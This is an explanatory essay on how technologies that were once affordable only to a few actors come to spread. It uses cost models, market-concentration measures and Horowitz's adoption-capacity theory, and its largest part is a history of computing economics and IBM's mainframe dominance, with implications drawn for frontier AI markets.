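# Technologies that began too costly for all but a few: mainframes, uranium enrichment, spaceflight and what they suggest about frontier AI

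## What does it mean for a costly technology to spread?

At first, only governments and a few large companies could pay for mainframe computers, uranium enrichment and spaceflight. A mainframe is a large central computer that many people in an organisation share. Enrichment raises the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction, so that the uranium can fuel a power reactor or, at much higher proportions, a nuclear weapon. Spaceflight depends on launch, which means using rockets to lift satellites and people into orbit.

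Computers, uranium enrichment and spaceflight then spread in different ways. Computers became so cheap that almost anyone could own one. More countries gained the ability to enrich uranium than chose to do it. Launch prices also fell, but one company, SpaceX, came to carry most of the mass that reaches orbit. A high starting price is evidently a poor guide to who will have a technology a few decades later. This matters for forecasts about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date, which only a few developers can now afford to build. A forecaster reasoning from computers will expect everyone to end up with such models, while one reasoning from launch will expect a dominant supplier with many customers.

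### Use, possession and production

A technology spreads when the number of actors who use, possess or can produce it grows. Political scientists usually call this diffusion, but in enrichment that word also names an industrial process. Someone who buys a ticket on a large passenger jet uses the technology, while the airline that buys the aircraft possesses it and decides where it flies. Only a handful of companies can produce such jets, and very few have joined them since the 1960s, despite the enormous growth in air travel.

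A state can also have a latent capability, meaning that it could produce a technology but has not. Many states that could have built nuclear weapons have instead relied on an alliance with the United States, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz observed in a passage quoted in Albert Chavez's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power*.

The way a technology spreads affects how much its users depend on suppliers. A supplier can cut off a customer who only uses its service. It has much less power over a customer who owns the equipment, though the owner may still need spare parts and advice, and almost none over a rival that can build its own. If a technology has spread to fifty countries, all of them could still depend on a supplier, or all could be able to produce it themselves.

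### Two costs that can move in opposite directions

Frontier cost is the cost of producing the best performance available at a given date. Fixed-capability cost is the cost, at a given date, of reaching a fixed level of performance. People who disagree about whether a technology is getting cheaper are often talking about different costs.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) uses a simple model of AI training that makes the difference between fixed-capability cost and frontier cost exact. In the model, p = f(i), where i is the money a developer invests in computation and p is the performance of the resulting AI system. The function f combines how much computation a dollar buys with how much performance a given amount of computation yields. Both improve over time, so the same investment yields better performance. The fixed-capability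 cost of a performance level p* is the value of i that solves f(i) = p* in a given year, and it falls as f improves. The frontier cost is the amount the biggest spender decides to invest, which need not fall when techniques improve.

A hypothetical technology shows how far the two can diverge. In year 0, level 0 of performance costs $1 million, and each higher level costs twice as much as the one below it. Better methods halve the cost of every level every two years. The leading firm starts with a budget of $16 million and doubles its spending every four years, while a small firm never has more than $1 million to spend.

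| | Year 0 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reaching level 4 | $16 million | $1 million |
| Leading firm's spending | $16 million | $64 million |
| Level the leading firm reaches | 4 | 10 |
| Level the small firm reaches | 0 | 4 |

Over eight years, the frontier cost has quadrupled, from $16 million to $64 million, while the fixed-capability cost of level 4 has fallen by 94%. The small firm can now do what only the leader could do at the start, but it is six levels behind the leader instead of four. The gap widened only because the leader spent more. On a constant $16 million, the leader would have reached level 8 and the gap would have stayed at four. Level 4 has therefore spread, but the best performance has not, and it has become more exclusive if fewer firms can raise $64 million than could raise $16 million.

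Real costs can fall faster than these invented ones. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

### Why scale limits the number of producers

A producer that can afford to enter a market may still be unable to survive in it. The minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a plant or project can produce at close to the lowest unit cost. *Economies of Scale*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the usual pattern, in which unit costs fall as a plant grows until it reaches a critical size, after which further growth saves nothing. A plant well below that size has to charge more than its rivals or lose money.

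The University of Toronto's *Long run competitive equilibrium in an economy with production* gives the number of producers a competitive market can support as total output divided by the output of one producer at the efficient scale. Lumen Learning, an educational publisher, uses the example of dishwashers. If buyers want a million a year and the efficient plant makes 10,000, the market has room for 100 plants. If the efficient plant made 250,000, the market would have room for four. The number of producers can therefore grow because demand grows or because a new method works well at a smaller size. Cheaper production alone does not increase it. If a new method halves the unit cost but only in a plant ten times as large, prices fall and the number of plants probably falls too.

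High fixed costs have the same effect. Suppose that designing a product costs F, however many units the firm sells, and that each unit then costs c to make. The average cost of q units is F/q + c. If F is $100 million and c is $10, the average cost is $110 for a firm that sells a million units, $20 at 10 million and $11 at 100 million. The average never stops falling, so no output meets a strict textbook definition like the one in McGraw Hill's *Key Terms*, which is the lowest output at which the cost curve stops falling. The looser definition gives 100 million units, where the average cost is within 10% of its lower limit of $10. If the whole world buys 150 million units, only one firm can reach that scale, a situation economists call a natural monopoly. Raising F tenfold raises the necessary scale tenfold.

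The limit applies only to producers that have to compete on price. A government that wants its own supply for security can run a small, inefficient plant and cover the loss with taxes, so an industry may have more producers than the limit allows. It may also have fewer firms than plants, since one firm can own several.

### Measuring concentration

Concentration is the share of output or capacity that the few largest producers hold. The simplest measure adds up the shares of the largest one, three or four. Competition authorities also use the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of producers' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a hundred equal producers score 100. Under their 2023 guidelines, the US authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than a set amount and leaves it above 1,800. The earlier threshold was 2,500 (Congressional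 Research Service, 2024).

Any such figure depends on what the shares measure, such as capacity or output. Imagine six producers, of which the largest can make 25 units a year and the others 15 each. This year the largest runs at full capacity, while the other five, whose product is more expensive, make one unit each. The largest producer then has 25% of the capacity and 83% of the output. The index is 1,750 by capacity, just under the American threshold, and 7,000 by output, although a simple count gives six producers in both cases.

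These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. Output shows which producers buyers depend on today. Capacity shows who could take over if the leader stopped selling or doubled its price, provided that the idle plants work and still have their staff. The number of producers matters most to a government that wants to keep a dangerous product out of certain hands, because a determined buyer may need only the smallest one. The choice of unit also matters. A haulier with very large lorries can carry half of a country's freight by weight while making only a tenth of the country's freight journeys. The ability to produce can spread while output becomes more concentrated, as would happen if four small producers joined the existing six while the leader's share of output rose to 90%.

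### Money and organisational change

An actor that can pay for a technology may still be unable to use it, which measures of cost and scale don't capture. Horowitz (2010) developed adoption-capacity theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* to explain why some new ways of fighting spread widely and others hardly at all. Horowitz argues that a state needs both the money to buy or build the technology and the capacity to change how it recruits, trains and operates. How an innovation spreads depends on how much of each it requires.

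The financial side covers the unit cost of the hardware and whether anyone outside the armed forces wants it. In his dissertation, also called *The diffusion of military power*, Horowitz predicts that as unit cost rises and commercial uses dwindle, adoption slows, alternatives such as alliances become more attractive, and the advantage goes to states that are already rich and powerful. Commercial uses speed adoption because firms seeking profit pay for the development and imitate one another across borders. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) contrasts railways with stealth technology. Freight traffic spread railways around the world so quickly that no army could keep a lasting lead in them, whereas stealth technology has no civilian market.

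A technology that requires a large organisational change also has fewer adopters, but wealth does not help an organisation make that change and may hinder it. The change is hardest when it disrupts what an organisation sees as its central task or threatens the standing of the people who run it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but because it was the world's best at fighting with battleships, it saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter planes for them. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in the battleship and turned the carrier into a mobile airfield. The theory therefore implies that smaller and nimbler actors can gain from technologies that require such change.

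Horowitz's cases differ in how much money and organisational change they require. Carrier warfare needs a great deal of both, and most navies have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles to carriers. Nuclear weapons need much money but little reorganisation, so they have tended to widen the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Suicide bombing costs very little, yet it did not spread to every armed group. Horowitz (2010), in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, attributes this to the changes in training and recruitment it involves: long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, whereas al-Qaeda, which had no operational habits to unlearn, did.

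"Cost" in this theory could mean frontier cost or fixed-capability cost, and the nuclear case suggests when each applies. Horowitz points out that even a rudimentary nuclear weapon is enormously powerful, so a state can build up a programme gradually and still end with something that matters, which is not true of a battleship. The fixed-capability cost, which usually falls, determines who can join when an old version is still good enough, but if a technology's value lies in being better than a rival's, a newcomer has to pay the frontier cost.

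The evidence for the organisational half of the theory is weaker than the evidence that money matters. Horowitz studied 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to adopt suicide bombing. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, object that he counted a group's age from its founding to 2006 even if it had lasted only a year. They add that 18 of his 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many new groups may simply have wanted to use the tactic. When they included how mechanised the enemy's army was, as a measure of incentive, the effect of organisational age was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models. Horowitz replied that the relevant distinction is whether a group formed before or after the tactic first appeared in the early 1980s, and that tanks have little bearing on attacks against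 static targets, which most suicide bombers choose.

His point about tanks is fair, but it does not answer the deeper objection that a list of adopters cannot separate actors that are unable to adopt a technology from those that do not want it. A country that buys its enriched uranium from abroad, for example, may be unable to enrich its own or may not want to. The theory also deals with adopters, not suppliers. The number of companies that can survive by selling a technology depends on demand and minimum efficient scale, whatever the customers' habits.

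### Frontier AI

Developers train a frontier model by running vast amounts of computation over vast amounts of data, and most customers then use the finished model over the internet. Training is a large fixed cost, while answering one more query adds little. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) infers from this a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, citing an estimate of over $100 million to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model of that year. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review for governments, finds that only a few companies can afford training on this scale. Use has spread much further than production. *Diffusion not just innovation to determine AI impact*, a commentary in the financial magazine The Asset, puts the monthly users of generative AI at roughly 16% of the world's working-age population and finds the fastest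 uptake outside the countries that lead its development. Possession can also spread through open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run them without paying for the training. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes a growing number of American companies that rely on Chinese open-weight models. In 2018 Horowitz thought that either concentration or spread might come to dominate. If the necessary computing power priced out all but the wealthiest companies and countries, advanced AI would make the strong stronger. But it might instead spread widely, because a trained algorithm is software and takes far less hardware to run than to create.

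## How did computers become affordable to almost everyone?

In 1951 the office-machine company Remington Rand launched UNIVAC, the first major computer on the market, at about $1 million. It installed fewer than 50, according to Minnesota Computing History's *IBM in the Computer Era*. IBM followed with the 701 and produced fewer than 20, mainly for government agencies, such as the National Security Agency and the Weather Bureau, and aerospace firms, such as Boeing and Lockheed.

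The state also paid for the largest computers of the decade. In the mid-1950s IBM won a contract for more than four dozen machines for SAGE, the US Air Force's radar and air-defence system. Each weighed 250 tons, contained 55,000 vacuum tubes and filled half an acre. IBM received $500 million for the project, or roughly $10 million per machine, and later used what it had learned about real-time computing and networking in its work for civilian customers.

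Businesses and universities began to rent computers in large numbers when IBM offered smaller ones. Minnesota Computing History puts the rent of the IBM 650, released in 1954, at roughly $1,000 a month, though a full installation probably cost much more. Even that rent came to more in a year than most American families earned. IBM installed over 2,000 of the 650s. Its next success, the 1401, used transistors instead of tubes and passed 10,000 installations.

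Designing the machines was also expensive. In 1964 IBM introduced System/360, a family of compatible computers that ranged from small business models to near-supercomputers, to replace several product lines that could not work together. A journalist called it "IBM's $5 billion gamble". The $5 billion paid for factories and rental machines as well as design, so the design work cost much less, although people often quote the full sum as the development cost. The total was still close to IBM's entire revenue for 1967, which History of Computer Communications' *Timesharing* gives as $5.3 billion.

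### Grosch's law

Early buyers had a good reason to prefer large computers. In 1953 Herbert Grosch, an American computing specialist, proposed that the cost of a calculation falls with the square root of a machine's speed. Grosch's law is better known in an equivalent form, in which computing power rises with the square of price:

P = kC²

In the formula P = kC², C is the price of a machine, P is the number of operations it performs per second, and k grows as technology improves. A machine that costs four times as much is sixteen times as powerful. One $4 million computer does the work of sixteen $1 million computers, which would cost $16 million together. The cost per unit of power is C/P, or 1/(kC), so the $4 million machine does each calculation for a quarter of the price.

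Grosch illustrated the law with multiplication. One multiplication cost about four cents on a desk calculator. A large computer could do a million in an hour for $400, or 25 for a cent, which made each one a hundred times cheaper. Under his law, the computer had to be 10,000 times as fast to achieve that saving.

Under the law, firms save money by sharing a computer. If n firms would each need a machine of price C, one machine powerful enough for all of them costs √n times C, so each firm's share is C/√n. Sixteen firms that would otherwise spend $1 million each can share a $4 million machine for $250,000 each.

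Grosch's law says that a computer's performance rises with its price raised to the power of 2. Kenneth Knight, a management researcher, tested this in the 1960s on 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and another 63 from 1963 to 1967. For machines up to 1961, he found an exponent of 2.18 on commercial work and 1.92 on scientific work. For the later group, he found 2.5 and 3.1. *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016), a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, refitted his data and got 2.38 and 3.56 for the earlier machines and 2.85 and 2.94 for the later group. The post concludes that the law had broken down by 1963. But the later exponents are above 2, so large machines gave even more computing per dollar than the law predicted. With an exponent of 2.5, a $4 million computer does the work of 32 computers costing $1 million each, twice as many as under Grosch's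 law.

These estimates are rough. Knight did not explain where he got his rental prices, and individual years fit the square law poorly, as The Shape of Code's *Early research on economies of scale for computer systems* (2025) points out. Rents also reflect what manufacturers charged, not necessarily what the machines cost to build, so pricing policy could account for some of the apparent economy of scale. Either way, the large machine was the better bargain for buyers.

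### Time-sharing

At first, users could share a computer only by handing in their jobs and waiting for operators to run them one after another. Time-sharing removed the wait by switching the computer between users' programs so quickly that each user seemed to have the whole machine. A group led by Fernando Corbató demonstrated it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in November 1961. Early funding again came from the state, through the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency. The agency gave MIT's project $3 million a year, and by 1967 the agency was spending an estimated $12 million on more than a dozen time-sharing projects.

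A time-sharing customer needed only a terminal, a telephone line and money for the computer time it used, so companies that could not justify a mainframe could buy time on one. They were already used to buying computing as a service. In 1966 about 800 service bureaus, which processed data for other firms, had revenues of $650 million, growing by 40% a year. Time-sharing was still a small market, worth about $20 million in 1968, but many people expected computing to become a utility like electricity.

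Time-sharing did not make computers affordable to almost everyone, largely because of telephone charges. According to History of Computer Communications, these charges made time-sharing unprofitable when a terminal was more than a hundred miles from the computer. By 1970, General Electric had never made a profit from time-sharing, though it believed it held 40% of the market.

Cheaper computers made sharing less worthwhile, even if Grosch's law still held. If a machine large enough for one firm costs $100,000 a year and a hundred such firms share a larger one, the law implies that each pays $10,000. Each firm saves $90,000, far more than the $5,000 it spends on telephone calls to use the shared machine. If all computers then become fifty times cheaper while telephone calls cost the same, a firm's own machine costs $2,000 a year. Its share of the large one costs $200, but the telephone bill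 brings the total to $5,200. The firm now saves money by buying its own machine, even though the shared one is still ten times cheaper per calculation.

### Minicomputers

The minicomputer gave many organisations a computer they could afford to own. The best-known early model, the PDP-8 from Digital Equipment Corporation, went on sale in 1965 for about $18,000. At that price a laboratory could buy one for a single experiment, and a factory could buy one to control a single process. Neither had to ask a central computing department for time.

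Between 1968 and 1972, 91 new companies introduced minicomputers, many of them with money from stock-market investors eager for technology shares. Greenstein (1996), in *From Superminis to Supercomputers*, describes how their use then widened. In 1968 a buyer with general-purpose work had few alternatives to a mainframe. During the 1970s suppliers developed general-purpose software for minicomputers, so minicomputers could take over small tasks from mainframes. This suited organisations that wanted each department to run its own computing. By 1981 makers of the larger models, known as superminis, could also offer customers bigger machines to move up to as their needs grew.

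The mainframe business kept growing too. According to industry figures that Greenstein cites, minicomputer shipments rose from $1.8 billion in 1976 to $7.7 billion in 1982, while mainframe shipments rose from over $5 billion to $10.6 billion. Minicomputers took some work from mainframes, but much of their growth must have come from work that people had not previously done on computers.

### Microprocessors and personal computers

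The first microprocessor, a single chip containing a computer's central processor, appeared in 1971. Designing a chip and equipping a factory to make it are large fixed costs, but each additional copy costs very little. Economies of scale, which had previously favoured buyers of the biggest computers, now favoured companies that sold the most chips, and the way to sell many chips was to put them in small, cheap machines.

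In 1975 hobbyists could buy the Altair 8800, a computer kit, for under $400. It came without a keyboard or screen, and few people could do anything practical with it. The Apple II of 1977 was much easier to use and started at about $1,300, although most owners soon spent more on a disk drive and other extras. IBM's Personal Computer followed in 1981 at about $1,600 for the most basic version. The new buyers were households, schools, small businesses and office workers who wanted a machine on their own desks. Greenstein notes that in 1981 people used personal computers largely as sophisticated terminals, and that they could replace a mainframe only for very small problems.

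Grosch thought his law would survive cheap microprocessors. In Computerwoche's *Grosch's Law Revisited*, written about 25 years after he proposed the law, he argued that a $5,000 desktop machine runs out of numbers to process in less than a second. To do real work, he argued, it needs disks, more memory, printers and software, which raise its price above $5,000. He was right that the processor is only part of the cost of a computer. But his argument assumes that an owner needs to keep the processor busy. That was true of the machine in his 1953 example, which wasted $400 for every idle hour. Someone with a cheap microprocessor can leave it idle for most of the day and lose almost nothing.

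Researchers argued for much of the 1980s about whether Grosch's law still held. Ein-Dor (1985), in *Grosch's law re-revisited*, found that it seemed to hold among computers of similar size and power, but not between computers that differed in size and power, so buyers could no longer assume that a mainframe would compute more cheaply than a minicomputer. A reply, *Comments on "Grosch's law re-revisited"* (1986), concluded that the law no longer applied to minicomputers. Mendelson (1987), in *Economies of scale in computing*, found constant returns to scale, which means that twice the money buys twice the power.

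One economist objected in a letter to *ACM forum* (1988) that Mendelson's reasoning was circular because he had assumed constant returns. But *Computer hardware performance* (1989) also found no economies of scale among mainframes and superminis between 1981 and 1985. By the early 1990s the question mattered much less, because computers built around microprocessors had displaced most of the older designs. Today's large systems still have some economies of scale, as The Shape of Code notes, but they come from bulk discounts and spreading fixed costs over many machines.

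### How fast prices fell

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) provides the longest record of computing costs, comparing 253 devices by the cost of a standard amount of calculation. From 1945 to 1980 that cost fell by about 31% a year, halving roughly every two years. After 1980 it fell by about 47% a year, halving in just over a year. (Nordhaus gives the declines as logarithmic rates of 37% and 64%.) After adjusting for inflation, an amount of computing that cost 3.4 cents on a typical 1960s machine cost about two millionths of a cent in the 1990s. The estimates exclude software, which became a large part of what users paid for.

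Mainframes also became much cheaper for a given performance. Greenstein used a trade survey of installed computers to estimate what it cost manufacturers to supply a mainframe of constant speed, memory and age. His index of this cost fell from 100 in 1968 to 6 in 1981, or by about 20% a year. A machine that cost $1 million to supply at the start would have cost $60,000 at the end, before inflation. When he allowed the strength of competition to differ between three periods, the index fell only to 19.4, which would make the same machine cost $194,000. Both estimates are unreliable for the early years, possibly because the survey changed its coverage, but the long decline is clear in each. Greenstein also found that buyers' prices fell partly because suppliers' market power changed, so better technology explains only part of the saving.

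Falling component costs were necessary for computers to spread, but they do not explain the timing. Costs had been falling rapidly since the 1940s, first with vacuum tubes and then with transistors, yet for most of that time only large organisations owned computers. Nordhaus found that costs fell most slowly between about 1975 and 1985, by only about 19% a year, and could not explain the slowdown. Personal computers reached households in that same decade.

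The price of the smallest useful machine better explains when computers spread. While that price was in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, even a large percentage fall made computers affordable to only a few more organisations. Once it was in the low thousands, a smaller percentage fall could make them affordable to millions more people.

Price mattered so much because a small computer was useful even when others had much larger ones. Someone who wants to write letters or keep a shop's accounts gains nothing from matching the computer at a bank. A weak computer is little help for a few uses, such as breaking a rival's codes. But most buyers had ordinary work to do, and once a cheap computer could do it, the fixed-capability cost determined whether they could buy one.

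### The most powerful machines

Bills did not fall in the same way for customers who wanted the best performance. Greenstein's sample of mainframes shows how rents and speeds changed at the top of the market, with rents in 1982 dollars and speeds in millions of instructions per second.

| | 1968 | 1981 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly rent | $80,100 | $58,400 |
| Highest monthly rent | $384,400 | $337,900 |
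| Average speed | 0.33 | 2.22 |
| Highest speed | 1.2 | 99 |

The highest rent fell by only 12% in thirteen years, while the highest speed rose about eightyfold. The fastest machine was not necessarily the most expensive, and the sample does not include every mainframe, but buyers at the top clearly took most of the technical progress as extra power rather than lower rents. Greenstein estimates that the three largest size classes provided 21% of the benefit that buyers gained from mainframes in 1968 and 54% in 1981, when they made up only a quarter of installed machines. Their owners used them for work that had previously been impossible, such as letting many people search a large database at once.

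Supercomputers, the fastest machines of their day, became more expensive. The Cray-1 that Los Alamos National Laboratory received in 1976 cost about $8 million, or roughly $45 million in 2025 money. El Capitan, the fastest machine in the public ranking of November 2025, was ordered by the US government for about $600 million. Scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory use it to simulate nuclear weapons. The price of the fastest machine rose more than tenfold in real terms over half a century, while ordinary phones became faster than the Cray-1.

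Supercomputers depend on the microprocessor as much as phones do. A modern supercomputer combines many thousands of processors, and its owner can add power by buying more of them, along with the network, building and electricity to run them. The cost of the fastest machine therefore depends mainly on how much someone is willing to spend. In the 2025 ranking, governments and publicly funded centres owned eight of the ten fastest, and Microsoft and the Italian oil company Eni owned the other two. Entry is voluntary, so the ranking omits many private machines, but their owners also need budgets far beyond those of an ordinary firm.

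## Why did IBM keep the mainframe market while computing spread around it?

IBM kept most of the mainframe market while computers spread to laboratories, offices and homes. Usselman (1993), in *IBM and its Imitators*, puts its share of the American computer market, excluding personal computers, at about 85% from the mid-1950s to the mid-1980s, but does not say whether this is a share of sales, value or machines. Estimates based on the value of installed general-purpose computers were usually lower, at around 70% in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Counting machines gives a similar share for later years. Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, used an annual survey covering more than half of the large computing sites in the United States. IBM machines were about 73% of the mainframes at those sites in 1989 and 68% in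 1994.

IBM's share looks much smaller in a broader market. Economists who worked on IBM's antitrust defence counted revenue from all data processing, including minicomputers, disk drives and service bureaus, and put IBM's share at about a third for the early 1970s. Both sides could defend their figures, because IBM's share was falling in computing as a whole but not by much in mainframes. If IBM had sold 70% of the mainframes and no minicomputers in both 1976 and 1982, the faster growth of minicomputers would have cut its share of the two markets combined from about 51% to 41%, even as its own sales doubled.

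IBM owed its early lead to its older business of leasing punched-card machines. Its salesmen earned more when they found new uses for the equipment, so they learned each customer's procedures in detail, and its factory routinely adapted machines to individual orders. Usselman argues that early computers required the same skills. The Air Force chose IBM to manufacture the SAGE air-defence computers, citing IBM's experience with assembly and service, although the machine's academic designer preferred other firms. General Electric and RCA, both leading electronics companies, had strengths that mattered less to computer buyers, and both had left the business by the early 1970s. These skills explain how IBM got ahead in the 1950s, but its rivals had decades to learn them.

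### Competition between platforms

Bresnahan and Greenstein (1999), in *Technological Competition and the Structure of the Computer Industry*, explain IBM's persistence by treating platforms, rather than firms, as the competitors. A platform is a set of compatible hardware and software that both buyers and suppliers have invested in. IBM's System/360 was the most important early example. A customer could move to a larger model and keep its programs, data and staff skills. Other companies could sell software and equipment for the whole range, which made it more attractive to later buyers.

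Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on IBM machines and would have to spend $3 million to rewrite programs and retrain staff if it switched. A rival's incompatible computer that is 20% cheaper would save it $200,000 a year, so it would take 15 years to recover the cost of switching. A company buying its first computer has no switching costs and saves money from the first day. The rival can therefore win new customers with a discount too small to attract IBM's existing ones.

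IBM's competitors found customers mostly in niches. Burroughs, Univac, NCR and Honeywell each offered a general-purpose platform incompatible with System/360. Bresnahan and Greenstein note that NCR did well in retailing and some banking work, Honeywell and Univac found buyers in the federal government, and Control Data sold machines for heavy scientific calculation. None of them displaced IBM in ordinary business computing.

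Better components did not upset this arrangement, because IBM could put them into new models that ran the old programs, as it did in 1970 with System/370. Some economists regard this compatibility as a barrier IBM built against rivals, and others as a sensible way to preserve what customers had already spent. Both can be right, since in the example a compatible successor saves the customer $3 million when it replaces its machines and also lets IBM charge more than its rivals without losing the customer.

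### Plug-compatible equipment

Some companies competed with IBM by making equipment that worked with its computers, so customers didn't have to rewrite anything. From the late 1960s, Telex, Memorex and others sold tape and disk drives that plugged into IBM machines, typically for at least 10 to 20% less than IBM charged. The company in the example would benefit immediately from a 20% discount on a compatible product.

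IBM responded in 1971 by offering customers 8% off disk and tape drives on a one-year lease and 16% off on a two-year lease. The leases also kept those customers from switching until the term ended. Soon afterwards IBM raised the prices of its central processors, which had no plug-compatible substitute yet. Telex sued, won about $260 million in damages in 1973 and lost the award on appeal in 1975.

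That year Gene Amdahl, one of the chief designers of System/360, delivered the first computer from his own company. It ran IBM's software faster than IBM's largest machines and cost less. IBM responded in 1977 with a more powerful model and sharp price cuts on its older ones. Direct competitors of this kind lowered prices but won only a modest share of installed machines. In the survey data, Amdahl made roughly 3% of installed mainframes in 1989 and 6% in 1994. Its share by value was probably higher, since it sold only large systems.

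Makers of plug-compatible machines also strengthened the IBM platform they competed with. Every Amdahl computer added to the market for software written for IBM machines, and IBM still decided how the platform would develop. When IBM moved to a new 64-bit design around 2000, Amdahl and Hitachi left the American market for compatible mainframes instead of paying to copy the design.

### Indirect entry

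The more serious challenge came from companies that had first succeeded in markets where IBM's platform offered buyers little. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this indirect entry. A new platform starts in a new segment, where no established supplier is protected by existing compatible software. It gains users, programs and suppliers there, and only later becomes good enough to compete for the older segment's customers.

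Minicomputers followed this route. Their first buyers were engineers and scientists who could write their own programs and had little need for IBM's salesmen. In 1977 Digital Equipment Corporation introduced the VAX, a larger minicomputer with hardware similar to its predecessors'. It sold the VAX to technical users first, then added business software, simple maintenance contracts and a wider range of compatible sizes. Independent companies such as Oracle wrote database programs for such machines, and the VAX became a practical choice for commercial work. IBM also sold medium-sized computers, but according to Bresnahan and Greenstein, none became a lasting platform on the scale of System/360. They do not settle whether IBM failed to see the new segment, preferred to let others test it, or wanted to protect its existing products.

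The microcomputer market was even easier to enter. Steve Wozniak designed the first Apple computer in weeks, and Dan Bricklin designed the first spreadsheet program in a few months. At first, microcomputers took little business from established suppliers except in time-sharing and dedicated word processing, which were minor uses of larger computers.

IBM also entered this segment, and its Personal Computer division grew into a $4 billion business that would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own. But IBM bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, and other manufacturers could buy both and build compatible machines. Customers' investments in software now gave them a reason to stay with a platform that IBM did not control.

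Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson (2012), in *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, attribute IBM's loss of control of the PC market to conflicts between its PC and mainframe divisions. A firm's divisions have to share some assets, such as a reputation for reliability. Mainframe customers might want slow, thorough testing from IBM, while PC buyers want new models quickly. One reputation cannot easily serve both, so the managers of the two businesses fight over what the company should promise. On this view, IBM was well managed, but the strengths behind its success in mainframes hampered it in PCs. The argument helps explain why a rich incumbent may fail to copy an entrant, though the evidence comes from detailed histories of only two companies, IBM and Microsoft.

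Small computers began to threaten mainframes directly at the end of the 1980s, when networks made it practical to combine them. In a client/server system, a person works on a PC (the client), which requests data and processing from a more powerful shared machine (the server). The servers were often workstations, originally developed for individual engineers. PCs already had millions of users, and database software had matured on minicomputers, so mainframe competitors no longer had to build a platform from scratch.

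Established companies suffered badly. IBM lost about $16 billion from 1991 to 1993. Wang, which had prospered from word processors and minicomputers, filed for bankruptcy in 1992, and Compaq, a PC maker, bought Digital Equipment in 1998. The minicomputer makers had entered the market indirectly, but that did not protect them when another platform entered the same way.

Mainframe use was still growing at the time, but more slowly. In the survey, sites that already had mainframes added about 30% to installed capacity each year in the mid-1980s and about 15% by the mid-1990s. That slowdown alone could badly hurt a manufacturer whose prices were falling. If the price per unit of capacity falls 20% a year and capacity grows 30%, sales revenue rises 4% a year. If growth then drops to 15%, revenue roughly halves in the first year and shrinks 8% a year after that. This calculation leaves out replacement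 sales and service, but it shows how a supplier could face a crisis while its customers kept nearly all their machines.

### Why large users moved late

Bresnahan and Greenstein's survey study followed 12,545 sites that had a mainframe in 1989. By the end of 1994, 60% had added minicomputers or workstations that might have been part of a client/server system, or 42% under a stricter definition based on the software those machines ran. Only 1,857 sites, or 15%, had retired their last mainframe by then, although others may have done so after dropping out of the survey.

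Cheaper hardware was a weak reason to leave the mainframe because hardware accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of a typical computing centre's budget. Halving its cost would save 10 to 12.5% of the total. To move, a company had to rewrite the programs that set out how it paid staff, approved loans or filled orders, and often had to change those procedures and people's jobs too. Bresnahan and Greenstein call this work co-invention because users have to invent a way of using a technology after its makers have invented it. Careful users also ran the old and new systems side by side until they trusted the new one, so they could be paying for both for many months.

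The study tested this explanation against several others by looking at which sites moved first. Organisations with complicated, unpopular mainframe systems had the most to gain from client/server computing, so they should have moved first if the benefits determined the timing and last if the cost of adjustment did. The study measured complexity by the software each site reported in 1989, then estimated how complexity affected the time a site took to buy its first server and to remove its last mainframe.

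Sites with complex computing were the last to move. Scientific users, whose calculations had little to do with how their organisations were run, moved first. A site where scientific programs made up a quarter of the software could expect to start about 13% sooner than a similar site with none. Oil, chemical and electrical companies were among the early movers, while banks, insurers and state and local governments were among the slowest. Sites that had written many of their own complex programs also started late, but once they had started, they finished no later than others.

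Sites with a lot of software from their hardware supplier were slower to begin the move, but there was little sign that they were slower to finish it. This suggests that IBM and other mainframe makers had not trapped their customers permanently. Programs from independent companies that ran on only one kind of mainframe did more to delay the end of the move. IBM and other large suppliers had rewritten their main products for the new machines, but many small software firms had too few customers to make that worthwhile.

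The evidence about when sites finished moving off the mainframe is thin, since 85% had not been observed to finish when the study ended. It also treats hardware purchases as a sign that software had changed. But the order in which industries moved fits the adjustment explanation well and supports a modified form of the platform theory. The investments that kept customers with IBM were largely the customers' own, and IBM benefited from them whether or not it had meant to make leaving difficult. The same organisations could still buy PCs for their offices, so computers spread through them long before they gave up their mainframes.

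### Antitrust and the separate pricing of software

The US government challenged IBM's position twice during the computer era. In a 1956 settlement IBM agreed to sell its machines as well as lease them and to license its patents, which helped leasing companies and makers of compatible equipment. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising the market for general-purpose computers. The trial began in 1975, and the government dropped the case in 1982, calling it without merit.

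The 1969 case may have had its largest effect before the trial. Until then IBM had included software and support in the price of its hardware, so independent programmers had to compete with products that seemed free. In June 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for many programs and services, and it lowered hardware prices by only 3%. This "unbundling" let independent software companies compete with IBM programs that now had a price of their own.

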